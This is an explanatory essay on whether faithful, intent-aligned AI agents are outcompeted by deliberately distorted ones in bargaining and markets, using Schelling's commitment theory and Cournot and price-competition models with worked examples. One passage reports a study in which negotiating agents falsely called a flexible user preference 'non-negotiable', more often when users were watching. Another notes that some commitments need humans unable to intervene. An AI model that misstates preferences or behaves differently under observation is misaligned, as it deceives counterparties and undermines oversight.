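# Does faithful intent alignment lose in competition between AI agents?

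## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

People and firms have begun to let AI agents bargain, buy and bid for them. Economists call the person or organisation that delegates such a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. Developers of AI agents commonly aim for intent alignment, which means that an agent tries to do what its principal wants. An argument from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, challenges this aim. When principals have conflicting interests, a principal may do better with an agent whose goals differ from her own, because the difference changes how the other side behaves. If so, agents that share their principals' goals may lose to tougher ones, and competition may drive them out.

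Suppose a van is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell it for anything above $10,000. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate the price. If both agents pursue exactly what their principals want and bargain equally well, they might settle on $15,000, which leaves each side $5,000 better off. Now suppose the buyer tells her agent to treat any price above $13,000 as worse than no van at all, even though she would gladly pay $14,000. If the seller's agent knows about this instruction, and knows that nobody can change it before the talks end, it can only choose between $13,000 and no sale. It accepts $13,000, and the buyer ends up $7,000 better off instead of $5,000.

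A faithful agent pursues its principal's true preferences over outcomes. The buyer's agent in the second case is a distorted agent, because the buyer deliberately gave it an objective that differs from her preferences. It is also a tougher agent, meaning it presses the other side harder than a faithful one would; a softer agent presses less hard. The distortion is risky because the agent would have walked away from a sale that both people wanted if the owner had needed at least $14,000.

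### Whose goals the agent serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to third parties, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines intent alignment as an AI that "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Korinek and Balwit read this as largely a matter of direct alignment, because H is the operator.

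The argument about tougher agents concerns direct alignment. In this argument, the operator has a self-interested reason not to use an agent that shares her goals. This differs from the more familiar worry that an operator may want something harmful to others.

Whether society loses by this is a separate question. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations whose AI systems compete fiercely. Each system harms the rival firm but can still count as socially aligned, because society permits legal competition that benefits consumers. By the same test, outsiders might have no reason to object to a tough purchasing agent, and an agent could be perfectly faithful and still do them great damage.

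### Binding oneself through a delegate

The idea is much older than AI agents. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set it out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He argued that in bargaining, the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says so. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying, so he really will refuse, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

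Using a delegate can commit the principal as the bet does, and Schelling gives two ways to do it. The principal may issue instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see them. For example, a board authorises its agent to spend up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the principal may bring in someone with different incentives. A car insurer can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it covers, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

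Schelling also illustrates the mechanism with a small game. One player, Column, chooses I or II. The other, Row, sees this choice and then chooses i or ii. Row may irrevocably hand his move to a delegate, who has his own payoffs.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side answers i | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| Row's side answers ii | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

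If Row keeps the move, he will answer I with i and II with ii, since those replies give him the most. Column foresees this and chooses II, which gives her 5 and Row 1. If Row instead hands the move to the delegate, who prefers i whatever Column does, Column gets 3 from I and only 2 from II. She therefore chooses I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the delegate's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3, which is more than the 1 he gets by keeping the move. Delegating works because the delegate is willing to answer II with i, a reply that would hurt Row. Column believes the delegate would do this, so she avoids II and the delegate never has to make that reply.

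### The argument step by step

Two terms from game theory make the claim precise. A best response is a choice that serves a party at least as well as any other, given what everyone else chooses. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every party is playing a best response, so no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model AI agents acting for people as a game with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents, who choose the moves, and one for the principals, who live with the results. They prove that perfect control of each agent by its principal does not guarantee a good outcome. Even when all agents are faithful, sharing their principals' preferences exactly, and play without error, the only equilibrium can leave the principals far worse off than they could have been. Sourbut and colleagues do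 not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. The present argument covers this by adding an earlier stage, in which principals configure their agents before the agents play. From here on, "delegation game" means this two-stage game.

The argument needs five premises about such a game:

1. Each principal chooses her agent's configuration, which covers everything she sets before play: the objective, the instructions, the limits and the choice of model.
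2. The other side learns the configuration and believes what it learns.
3. Nobody can change the configuration during play.
4. The other side adapts to the agent it faces, in a way that helps the principal who sent it.
5. The adaptation is worth more to that principal than the distortion costs her.

A faithful agent is therefore not a best response to another faithful agent. If everyone used faithful agents, someone would gain by switching to an agent that isn't faithful, so universal faithfulness is unstable.

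The last two premises carry most of the weight, and a little algebra shows why. Let *U* stand for the first principal's true payoff. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the moves that two faithful agents make in equilibrium, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the moves that result when she sends a distorted agent against a faithful one. Her gain from the distortion splits into two parts:

*U*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *U*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = [*U*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁, *s*₂)] + [*U*(*t*₁, *s*₂) − *U*(*s*₁, *s*₂)]

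The final bracket is her gain if the rival does not react. It can never be positive, because *s*₁ was already her best response to *s*₂, so any net gain must come from the rival's reaction. In the van sale, if the seller's agent still held out for $15,000, the buyer's agent would walk away and she would lose her $5,000. Because the seller's agent gives in, she gets $7,000 instead of nothing, for a net gain of $2,000.

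Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, reaches a matching result for the related question of when it is best to describe yourself honestly to your own AI proxy. With all other proxies held fixed, an honest report is optimal exactly when it leads the proxy to play the best action that any report could produce. For example, an advertiser's proxy might bid whatever value she reports in an auction where the winner pays her own bid. An honest report would earn her nothing, so she reports less. This corrects for a proxy that would otherwise bid too high, and it benefits her even if no rival learns of it. The commitment argument is about people who gain from a distortion even though they have nothing to correct.

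Objections to the argument target different premises. If an AI provider refuses to let users set certain objectives, users don't have the choice described in premise 1. Premise 2 fails if agents' configurations are hidden, and an agent's own statements are poor evidence of how it is configured. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that negotiating agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed constraint in 17.35% of runs with their users present and 2.92% without. One user had called a figure a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". A counterparty who knows that agents do this has good reason to discount such statements.

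Premise 3 fails if the buyer can send her agent new instructions once the seller refuses to budge. Schelling saw the same weakness in the bet on the house, where the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer. Premise 4 may fail because rivals could retaliate in kind instead of backing down, for example by counter-delegation, which means answering a distorted agent with a distorted agent of one's own. Deals may then collapse and leave both sides worse off, which puts premise 5 in doubt too. Schelling describes two parties who bargain by letter and each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives, so that there is no sale if the offers are incompatible.

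Another kind of objection accepts all five premises but disputes the conclusion. A principal who can bind herself honestly, for example by having a faithful agent sign an enforceable contract, may get the advantage without the distortion. How far this defends faithful agents depends on how "faithful" is defined.

### How strong is the claim?

People can mean at least three things when they say that distorted agents beat faithful ones. The local claim is that, in some interaction, some distortion does better than faithfulness against a faithful rival. The instability claim is that universal faithfulness is not an equilibrium. The dominance claim is that faithfulness is strictly dominated, meaning that a single other configuration does better whatever the other side does.

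Within one fixed game, the local claim implies the instability claim, since a single profitable switch is enough to upset an equilibrium. In practice, this implication can fail because a person may configure an agent once and use it for hundreds of dealings, and a walk-away price that wins one negotiation may ruin several others. For universal faithfulness to be unstable, the distortion must benefit the person on balance across everything the agent does, and it must be a configuration that someone can choose.

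The step from instability to dominance is much larger. In the van example, suppose the seller can also send a tough agent, one that refuses anything below $17,000. Two tough agents then have incompatible limits. The talks might collapse, or the limits might be less rigid than they look and the agents might compromise after a costly delay that leaves each principal with $4,000. The figures below are the buyer's gains, and the seller's are symmetric.

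| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent is faithful | Seller's agent is tough, and two tough agents get no deal | Seller's agent is tough, and two tough agents compromise late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Tough | $7,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

In both versions, the tough agent wins against a faithful one, so universal faithfulness is unstable. Faithfulness is strictly dominated only in the version with the late compromise, where toughness earns more against either type of opponent. Both principals therefore choose toughness, and each ends up with $4,000 instead of a possible $5,000.

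If two tough agents get no deal, the best response to a tough agent is a faithful one, so there is an equilibrium with one tough side and one faithful side. The two types can also coexist in a large population of buyers and sellers. When 40% of the agents on each side are tough, tough and faithful agents both earn $4,200 on average, and nobody has a reason to switch. Faithful agents remain the majority, though they earn less than they would if everyone were faithful. The conclusion that faithful alignment cannot last therefore needs the dominance claim or something close to it, because the five premises show only that universal faithfulness is unstable.

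### The argument in research on AI

Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, whereas the designers of an AI system have to choose them. Conitzer adds that whoever designs the algorithm has a strong form of commitment power and "might as well use it".

A Google DeepMind report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), warns of an "arms race" in commitments. Assistants that can commit more credibly are more likely to get what their users want, potentially leaving others worse off. In the report's example, Rita and Robert want different restaurants, suppliers or job candidates. If Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has to go along or bypass the assistant, and over time he may trust Rita less without knowing why. The consequences are more serious if the two are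 elected representatives dividing a public budget.

This is close to the argument about distorted agents but not the same, because a perfectly faithful assistant that moves first and cannot back down would also fit the description. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also notes that the ability to commit can help people cooperate. It raises a quite different concern about faithful agents, which is that an assistant aligned purely with its user may see defection as rational in collective action problems, where everyone does best if all cooperate.

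For premise 3 to hold, a principal who wants the advantage may have to give up her ability to correct the agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more over to AI agents.

Distortion need not harm the other side. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents that treat threats against a substitute goal as seriously as threats against what their principals care about. The hope is that anyone making threats will target the substitute, so that less is lost if they carry them out. Like any commitment, the substitute goal has to be credible to work, but unlike a vow never to give in, it does not harm the other party.

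The closest statement of the full argument is in *An Economy of AI Agents* by Hadfield and Koh (2025). They write that a principal often wants to delegate bargaining to someone less desperate for agreement, and that the practical limits on the preferences she can induce in a delegate are looser for AI agents than for humans. They sketch a "preference selection game", in which people first choose reward functions for their agents and the agents then bargain. They warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus the parties were bargaining over. They present this as a danger worth studying, and do not claim that faithful agents must lose. Their chapter also cites work that challenges the idea that language models have stable and steerable preferences. This gives grounds for doubting the argument's premises, because a principal needs reliable control over her agent's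 goals to distort them reliably. Hadfield and Koh point to economists' models of firms competing on price as a case in which the gain from a delegate whose goals differ from the principal's has been worked out in full.

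## Why can an agent with different goals earn more for the firm it represents?

In the best-known models of this gain, firms compete on quantity and the agents are human managers. Each firm's owner, the principal, cares only about profit. She hires a manager to run the firm and decides what his pay depends on, so she can give him a reason to pursue something other than profit.

Vickers (1985) argued in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* that when firms' results depend on one another, those that aim for maximum profit do not necessarily earn the most. In his simplest example, firm B has a market to itself and firm A is deciding whether to enter. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so a manager who maximises B's profit will share the market. A foresees this and enters. If A knew that B's manager would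 rather fight, A would stay out and B would keep the whole market. The manager would never have to fight, just as the delegate in Schelling's game never has to make the reply that would hurt Row.

Quantity competition is less favorable to the owner because the agent actually acts on its distorted objective. This costs the firm money every time, so the owner gains only if the rival's reaction is worth more than that cost.

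### Paying managers to sell more

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. With delegation, each owner picks a pay scheme for her manager, and everyone learns what it is before the firms choose their output.

In Vickers's model, the owner pays the manager for profit plus a bonus on each unit sold. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987), the manager's pay depends on profit and revenue (the money from sales before costs). Fanti, Gori and Sodini treat all three as versions of one model in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, because in each the owner chooses to reward sales as well as profit.

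In Fershtman and Judd's model, the manager's pay for producing one extra unit of output exceeds what that unit adds to the firm's profit, so he produces more than a profit-maximiser would. Sklivas finds that delegation moves the firms closer to perfect competition, in which no firm can influence the price. When firms compete by setting prices, owners instead want managers who compete less aggressively.

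### A worked example

Let the price be $100 minus the total number of units the two firms produce, and let each unit cost $40 to make. If firm 1 produces *q*₁ units and firm 2 produces *q*₂, firm 1's margin on each unit is 60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ dollars, and its profit is that margin times *q*₁.

In the first case, both agents are faithful. One more unit earns firm 1 the margin, but it also lowers the price by $1 on everything the firm sells. Firm 1's agent therefore raises output until the margin equals the number of units the firm sells, 60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ = *q*₁, so its best response is *q*₁ = (60 − *q*₂)/2. The same rule applies to firm 2's agent. Both agents are playing best responses only when each firm produces 20 units. The price is then $60, the margin is $20 and each firm earns $400.

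Now suppose firm 1's owner tells her agent to maximise 70% of profit plus 30% of revenue. For each unit sold, this objective counts

0.7 × (price − 40) + 0.3 × price = price − 28.

The agent behaves as if units cost $28 instead of $40. Its best response becomes *q*₁ = (72 − *q*₂)/2, while the faithful agent at firm 2 still follows *q*₂ = (60 − *q*₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives 28 units for firm 1 and 16 for firm 2. The price drops to $56, so the true margin is $16. Firm 1 earns 28 × 16 = $448, and firm 2 earns 16 × 16 = $256.

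If both owners give their agents the same distorted objective, each agent produces 24 units. The price is $52, the margin is $12 per unit and each firm earns $288.

| Agents | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faithful | 20 | 20 | $60 | $20 |
| Only firm 1's distorted | 28 | 16 | $56 | $16 |
| Both distorted | 24 | 24 | $52 | $12 |

The owners' choice of agents is then a game of its own, with these profits (firm 1's first):

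| | Firm 2 sends a faithful agent | Firm 2 sends a distorted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 sends a faithful agent | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| Firm 1 sends a distorted agent | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

If the rival firm's agent is faithful, an owner earns $448 with a distorted agent and $400 with a faithful one. If the rival's agent is distorted, she earns $288 with a distorted agent and $256 with a faithful one. Each owner therefore does better with a distorted agent whatever the other does, but when both use one, each earns $288 instead of the $400 they would earn if both agents were faithful. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms, though their customers pay a lower price.

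A bonus on units sold, as in Vickers's scheme, gives the same result. An agent that maximises profit plus $12 per unit also counts price − 28 for each unit, so with a constant unit cost the owner can use either scheme. When production costs nothing, only the unit bonus works, because revenue then equals profit and extra weight on revenue doesn't change the agent's choices. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) uses a bonus of 12 per unit, with free production and a price of 60 minus total output. The quantities are the same as here, at 20 each with no bonus, 28 against 16 when one agent has the bonus, and 24 each when both do.

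### Where the extra $48 comes from

The distorted agent in the example produces too much, given what its rival does. If firm 2 had stayed at 20 units, firm 1's 28 units would have lowered the margin to $12 and its profit to $336, which is $64 less than a faithful agent would have earned. Firm 2 instead cuts its output from 20 units to 16, which raises the price by $4 and earns firm 1 an extra $112 on its 28 units. Firm 1's net gain is $112 − $64 = $48. The earlier formula divides any gain from distortion into the same two parts, a loss if the rival does not react and a larger gain from the rival's reaction.

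Firm 2 cuts back out of self-interest. When firm 1 produces more, firm 2's margin on each unit shrinks, so it gains less from selling many units. A faithful agent at firm 2 produces one fewer unit for every two that firm 1 adds.

Firm 1's owner could not replace the distorted agent by simply announcing that she will produce 28 units, because she would not want to keep her word. If firm 2 believed her and produced 16, her most profitable output would be (60 − 16)/2 = 22 units, which would earn her $484 instead of $448. Firm 2 can do this calculation too, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. It can believe that an agent that treats units as costing $28 will produce 28 units, because that is the agent's best response to 16.

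### The general case

The same steps work for any size of distortion. Let *A* be the price at which nobody would buy (the demand intercept) minus the true unit cost, so *A* = 100 − 40 = 60 in the example. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the amounts by which the two agents understate cost. A faithful agent has *d* = 0, and the distorted agents above have *d* = 12.

Agent 1 maximises (*A* + *d*₁ − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, and its best response is *q*₁ = (*A* + *d*₁ − *q*₂)/2. Agent 2's is the same with the numbers swapped. Solving the pair gives

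*q*₁ = (*A* + 2*d*₁ − *d*₂)/3 and *q*₂ = (*A* + 2*d*₂ − *d*₁)/3.

Each extra dollar of distortion raises the firm's own output by two thirds of a unit and lowers the rival's by one third. The true margin is *A* minus total output, or (*A* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/3. Firm 1's true profit is margin times output:

Profit₁ = (*A* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)(*A* + 2*d*₁ − *d*₂)/9

The owner chooses *d*₁ to make this as large as possible. Raising *d*₁ by a small amount shrinks the left-hand bracket by that amount and enlarges the right-hand bracket by twice as much. She should stop where the two effects cancel, which is where 2(*A* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = *A* + 2*d*₁ − *d*₂. Rearranged, her best response is

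*d*₁ = (*A* − *d*₂)/4.

An owner who faces a tougher agent therefore distorts her own agent less, but still distorts it. If both owners follow this rule, *d* = (*A* − *d*)/4, so *d* = *A*/5 in equilibrium. With *A* = 60, *d* is $12, or 30% of the $40 unit cost. So the 30% weight on revenue in the example is the weight both owners would choose in equilibrium if they could pick any weight.

Two owners who think the problem through will each have their agent understate cost by $12. Against an agent that is faithful or tougher than faithful, no owner gains by understating cost by more than 60/4 = $15. If neither goes above $15, neither should go below (60 − 15)/4 = $11.25, and so neither should go above (60 − 11.25)/4, or about $12.19. Repeating the argument narrows the range toward $12.

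### The same profit as moving first

An owner whose rival always sends a faithful agent should choose *d* = *A*/4, which is $15 in the example. Her agent then produces 30 units and the rival's produces 15. The margin is $15 per unit, so her firm earns $450 and the rival's earns $225.

These are also the profits in a market where one firm moves first, a case Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934. The leader commits to an output, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. If the leader produces *q*₁, the follower produces (60 − *q*₁)/2, which leaves the leader a margin of (60 − *q*₁)/2 per unit. The leader's profit, *q*₁(60 − *q*₁)/2, is highest at 30 units, and the follower then produces 15.

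Huck and colleagues point out that an owner can bring about any pair of outputs on her rival's best-response line by choosing how far to distort her agent's goals. A Stackelberg leader chooses from the same pairs, so both pick the same one. The owner therefore earns a first mover's profit even though the two agents decide at the same moment.

When both firms commit, however, they lose less by committing to an objective than by committing to a quantity. If both bound themselves to 30 units, the price would be $40 and neither would earn anything. If both instead sent agents that understated cost by $15, each agent would anticipate the other's output and produce 25 units, and each firm would still earn $250.

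### Is faithfulness strictly dominated here?

In the two-by-two table it is, but that table offers only one kind of distorted agent. The profit formula covers the rest. Subtracting what a faithful agent would earn against the same rival from what a distorted one earns gives

Gain from distortion = *d*₁(*A* − *d*₂ − 2*d*₁)/9,

which is positive whenever *d*₁ is above zero and below (*A* − *d*₂)/2.

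Against a faithful rival, understating cost by any amount between $0 and $30 earns the firm more than faithfulness does. This range shrinks if the rival's agent also understates cost, but it doesn't disappear. A $12 understatement beats faithfulness as long as the rival's is below $36, the level at which the rival's agent puts 90% of its weight on revenue. Even if the rival's agent puts all its weight on revenue (*d*₂ = 40), any understatement below $10 still beats faithfulness. A $5 understatement therefore beats faithfulness whatever weight between 0% and 100% the rival's agent puts on revenue. Over that range faithfulness is strictly dominated, which is the strongest of the three claims people make for distorted agents.

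A rival with a bonus of $60 per unit would produce so much that a faithful agent would leave the market, and giving that agent different goals would not earn its firm any more. But the rival's owner would then be selling at cost and earning nothing, so she would do better with a smaller bonus.

The result depends on owners being able to choose mild distortions. Suppose an owner can choose only between a faithful agent and a very tough one that puts 60% of its weight on revenue and so understates cost by $24. Against a faithful agent, the very tough agent earns $432, more than the $400 a faithful one would earn. But two very tough agents produce 28 units each, push the price down to $44 and earn only $112 apiece, while a faithful agent facing a very tough one would earn $144. A faithful agent is then the best reply to a very tough one, as in the van sale when two tough agents get no deal,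 so faithful agents can survive.

Fanti and colleagues find that the standard result can fail when managers negotiate their bonuses with the owners. Depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the two products are, there may be several equilibria, or only one, in which both owners stick to profit maximisation. A manager whose pay rises with the bonus has an incentive to push for a larger one than the owner would choose, and an owner who would have to accept too large a bonus may prefer to offer none.

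Uncertainty also weakens the case for distortion. Fershtman and Judd find that owners distort less when they do not know their costs in advance, though the reduction is smaller when the two firms' costs tend to move together. Suppose each firm's unit cost in the example is equally likely to be $30 or $50. The owners set the weight on revenue before costs are known, and both agents learn both costs before they choose output. The equilibrium weight falls from 30% to about 26% if the costs are independent, and to about 27% if they are always the same. It falls because a fixed weight on revenue leads an agent to act as if the cost were lower than it is, and the gap in dollars is larger when the cost is high. An owner would prefer a larger gap when her cost is low, because each extra sale is then worth more.

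### From pay contracts to written objectives

An owner can influence a human manager's goals only through his pay, but she can write an AI agent's objective herself. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among AI agents in Cournot markets, includes the prompt template for language models that choose a firm's output. One line of the template is "maximise long-run profit for Firm 1". An owner could turn this faithful objective into the distorted one from the example by adding a few words, or she could leave the line as it is and enter $28 as the unit cost.

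Using an AI agent removes some of the obstacles that owners face with human managers. The distortion in the example earns the firm $48, so a manager who wanted $50 more to work under the unusual contract would cost more than the distortion earns. An AI agent does not need this extra pay. It also does not bargain over its bonus, so the exception that Fanti and colleagues found for managers with bargaining power mostly does not apply. The agent's objective can also be more detailed than a pay contract. For instance, it could vary the distortion with the firm's actual cost, which would address the uncertainty that makes owners of human-run firms more cautious.

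The owner also doesn't need very precise control over the agent's goals. Hadfield and Koh's chapter gave reasons to doubt that language models have preferences stable enough to steer, and an agent told to put 30% of its weight on revenue might well act as if the figure were 20% or 45%. This hardly matters against a faithful rival, because any weight below 75% earns the firm more than faithfulness would. Precision matters more when the rival is also tough, because the range of profitable weights is then narrower.

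Because objectives are easy to write, owners may choose ones that sound sensible but go too far. Economists have also studied managers whose pay depends on their firm's market share or on how its profit compares with its rival's. Fanti, Gori and Sodini report in *Managerial delegation theory revisited* that these schemes also lead to a prisoner's dilemma. An AI agent told to beat the competitor might try to maximise firm 1's profit minus firm 2's. In the example, this difference is (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ − *q*₂), or (60*q*₁ − *q*₁²) − (60*q*₂ − *q*₂²). Firm 2's output appears only in the second part, which agent 1 cannot affect, so agent 1 produces 30 units whatever firm 2 does. Against a faithful agent, it earns the Stackelberg leader's $450. Two agents with this instruction produce 30 units each, sell at cost and earn nothing.

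An owner can also commit through settings other than the agent's objective. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn, and connects this choice to the older work on managers because both involve commitment.

The models assume that the rival knows about the distortion and makes its best response. Economists usually assume this of experienced managers, but an AI agent may have been built or instructed to behave differently. In the example, a faithful rival should cut its output from 20 units to 16. If it cut only to 18, firm 1 would earn 28 × 14 = $392, and its owner would have done better with a faithful agent. The distortion is profitable only if the rival makes more than half of the predicted cut.

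## When does a tougher agent win, and when does a softer one?

In the quantity example, the tougher agent earned more because its rival cut output in response. If rivals instead answer an aggressive move with one of their own, toughness hurts the principal who chose it, and she may do better with an agent softer than a faithful one.

Actions are strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one side makes the other back off, and strategic complements if it makes the other respond in kind. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, trace the difference to how the move changes what a rival gains from being a little more aggressive itself. If firm 1 produces much more, an extra unit earns firm 2 less than before, so firm 2 produces less. If firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 loses customers. Cutting its own price by a dollar then costs firm 2 less, because it loses that dollar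 on fewer units, so it cuts its price too.

### When firms compete on price

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sells 60 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus half a unit for every dollar of its rival's price. If firm 1 charges *p*₁ and firm 2 charges *p*₂, firm 1's profit is *p*₁(60 − *p*₁ + *p*₂/2), and a faithful agent maximizes this by charging *p*₁ = 30 + *p*₂/4. Two faithful agents both charge $40, sell 40 units and earn $1,600.

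Suppose firm 1's owner tells her agent to treat each unit as costing $7.50. This makes the agent softer, because it charges $3.75 more than a faithful agent would, whatever its rival charges. In equilibrium it charges $44 and the faithful rival charges $41. Firm 1 sells 36.5 units and earns $1,606.

The owner could also make her agent tougher by having it treat each unit as costing minus $7.50, as if the firm received a bonus for every sale. That agent charges $36, the rival lowers its price to $39, and firm 1 earns $1,566. The table lists firm 1's profit first.

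| | Firm 2 sends a faithful agent | Firm 2 sends a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 sends a faithful agent | $1,600, $1,600 | $1,681, $1,606 |
| Firm 1 sends a soft agent | $1,606, $1,681 | $1,687.50, $1,687.50 |
| Firm 1 sends a tough agent | $1,566, $1,521 | $1,646.50, $1,526.50 |

The soft and tough agents both price $4 away from what would be best against a rival charging $40, which costs each of them $16 if the rival does not react. The soft agent's rival reacts by raising its price by $1, which gives firm 1 half a unit of extra sales, worth $22. The tough agent's rival instead lowers its price by $1, which costs firm 1 another $18.

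Faithfulness is still not a best response here. If firm 1's agent overstates cost by *c*₁ dollars and firm 2's by *c*₂, firm 1's owner gains

*c*₁(600 + 2*c*₂ − 56*c*₁)/225

compared with sending a faithful agent. Against a faithful rival, any overstatement below about $10.71 is profitable, and the best is about $5.36. The $7.50 overstatement beats faithfulness against any rival that charges a positive price and still makes sales. So faithfulness is strictly dominated in this market, as it was in the quantity example, but by a softer agent. Both owners gain when both use one, and their customers pay $45 instead of $40.

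An owner could miss this if she judged her agent by whether it beat the other firm. Compared with a faithful agent, a soft agent raises her profit by $6 and her faithful rival's by $81. A tough agent lowers her profit by $34, even though she finishes $45 ahead of the rival.

### How to tell which direction helps

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) derives a rule for when an owner benefits from an agent that chooses a higher action (output or price) than a faithful one would, and when she benefits from one that chooses a lower action. The rule covers symmetric two-player games with a single equilibrium. She wants an agent that goes higher if the rival would respond by moving its own action, up or down, in the direction that benefits her. If the rival would move the other way, she wants an agent that goes lower.

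| | Quantity example | Price example |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival raises its action, the owner | loses | gains |
| If her agent raises its action, the rival | lowers its own | raises its own |
| The owner wants an agent that | produces more | charges more |
| This makes the agent | tougher | softer |

In both examples, the owner benefits from an agent that overestimates the return on its own action. Heifetz and colleagues call such players optimists. They study games in which a player who takes action *x* against a rival's action *y* earns (α − *by* − *x*)*x*, where *b* measures how strongly one side's action affects the other. If more successful types spread through a population, everyone ends up overestimating α by

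*b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²).

The price example has α = 60 and *b* = −½, so the overestimate is about $5.45. The quantity example has *b* = 1, which is just outside the range the proof covers, but the formula still gives the $12 found earlier. Because *b* is squared in the numerator, the overestimate is positive whether the actions are substitutes or complements.

Bulow and colleagues show that price competition and quantity competition can each involve strategic substitutes or complements, depending on demand, so knowing whether firms set prices or quantities isn't enough to choose between a tougher and a softer agent. For example, firms that choose quantities can face strategic complements if a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of sales, in which case an owner would want a softer agent. Guessing wrong can be expensive. In the price example, a $7.50 distortion earns $6 in the right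 direction but loses $34 in the wrong one.

### Agents that weigh the rival's profit

An owner can also distort her agent's goals by making it care about the rival's profit. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that price and quantity competition can then lead to the same result.

In the price example, each owner wants her agent to value a dollar of the rival's profit a third as much as a dollar of her own. The agents are then reluctant to take customers from each other, and both charge $45. If the same two firms, with the same customers, instead choose quantities and let prices adjust, faithful agents produce 36 units each and the price is $48. In this case each owner wants a tougher agent, one that counts a dollar of the rival's profit as a loss of 20 cents. Output rises to 37.5 units per firm and the price falls to $45.

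| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful agents set prices | $40 | $1,600 |
| Faithful agents set quantities | $48 | $1,728 |
| Distorted agents set prices or quantities | $45 | $1,687.50 |

Distorted agents therefore raise profits in one market and lower them in the other. Both markets reach the same outcome because an owner cares only about the final prices and quantities. As in the quantity example, she picks a point on the rival's best-response line by choosing her agent's objective. If owners can induce the same response lines in both markets, they choose from the same points and pick the same one.

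This requires enough control over the agent's behavior. Miller and Pazgal explain that the sales incentives in Fershtman and Judd's model do not provide that control, because they shift a manager's response line without changing its slope. A weight on the rival's profit does change the slope. If the owners in this example could misstate only the unit cost, the price would be about $43.64 when agents set prices and $44.21 when they set quantities.

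Miller and Pazgal also find that an owner's best choice of manager depends on what her rival's manager sets. When the products are substitutes, she wants a softer manager if the rival sets a price and a tougher one if the rival sets a quantity, regardless of which her own manager sets.

Miller and Pazgal show that if owners have still more control, and can choose both the height and the slope of their managers' response lines, any combination of positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can be an equilibrium. People who write objectives for AI agents may have this much freedom. If they do, the theory no longer predicts a particular degree of toughness or softness.

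### Dividing a known sum

In bargaining, the other side may concede only up to a point, and demanding more than that leads to no deal. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide. Each first receives its minimum demand, if it has one, and they split the rest equally. If the minimums add up to more than $100, neither agent gets anything. A faithful agent has no minimum, because its principal prefers any amount to nothing.

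| | Tough agents demand at least $60 | Tough agents demand at least $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are faithful | $50, $50 | $50, $50 |
| The first is tough, the second faithful | $80, $20 | $70, $30 |
| Both agents are tough | $0, $0 | $50, $50 |

With minimums of $60, the principals face the same kind of choice as in the van sale when two tough agents get no deal. Game theorists call it chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Faithfulness is not dominated, meaning that a tough agent does not always earn more than a faithful one. When 60% of agents are tough, both kinds earn an average of only $32.

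With minimums of $40, a tough agent does better than a faithful one against either type of opponent, so faithfulness is strictly dominated. When both agents are tough, neither principal is worse off, because the two minimums leave $20 to split and each principal still gets $50.

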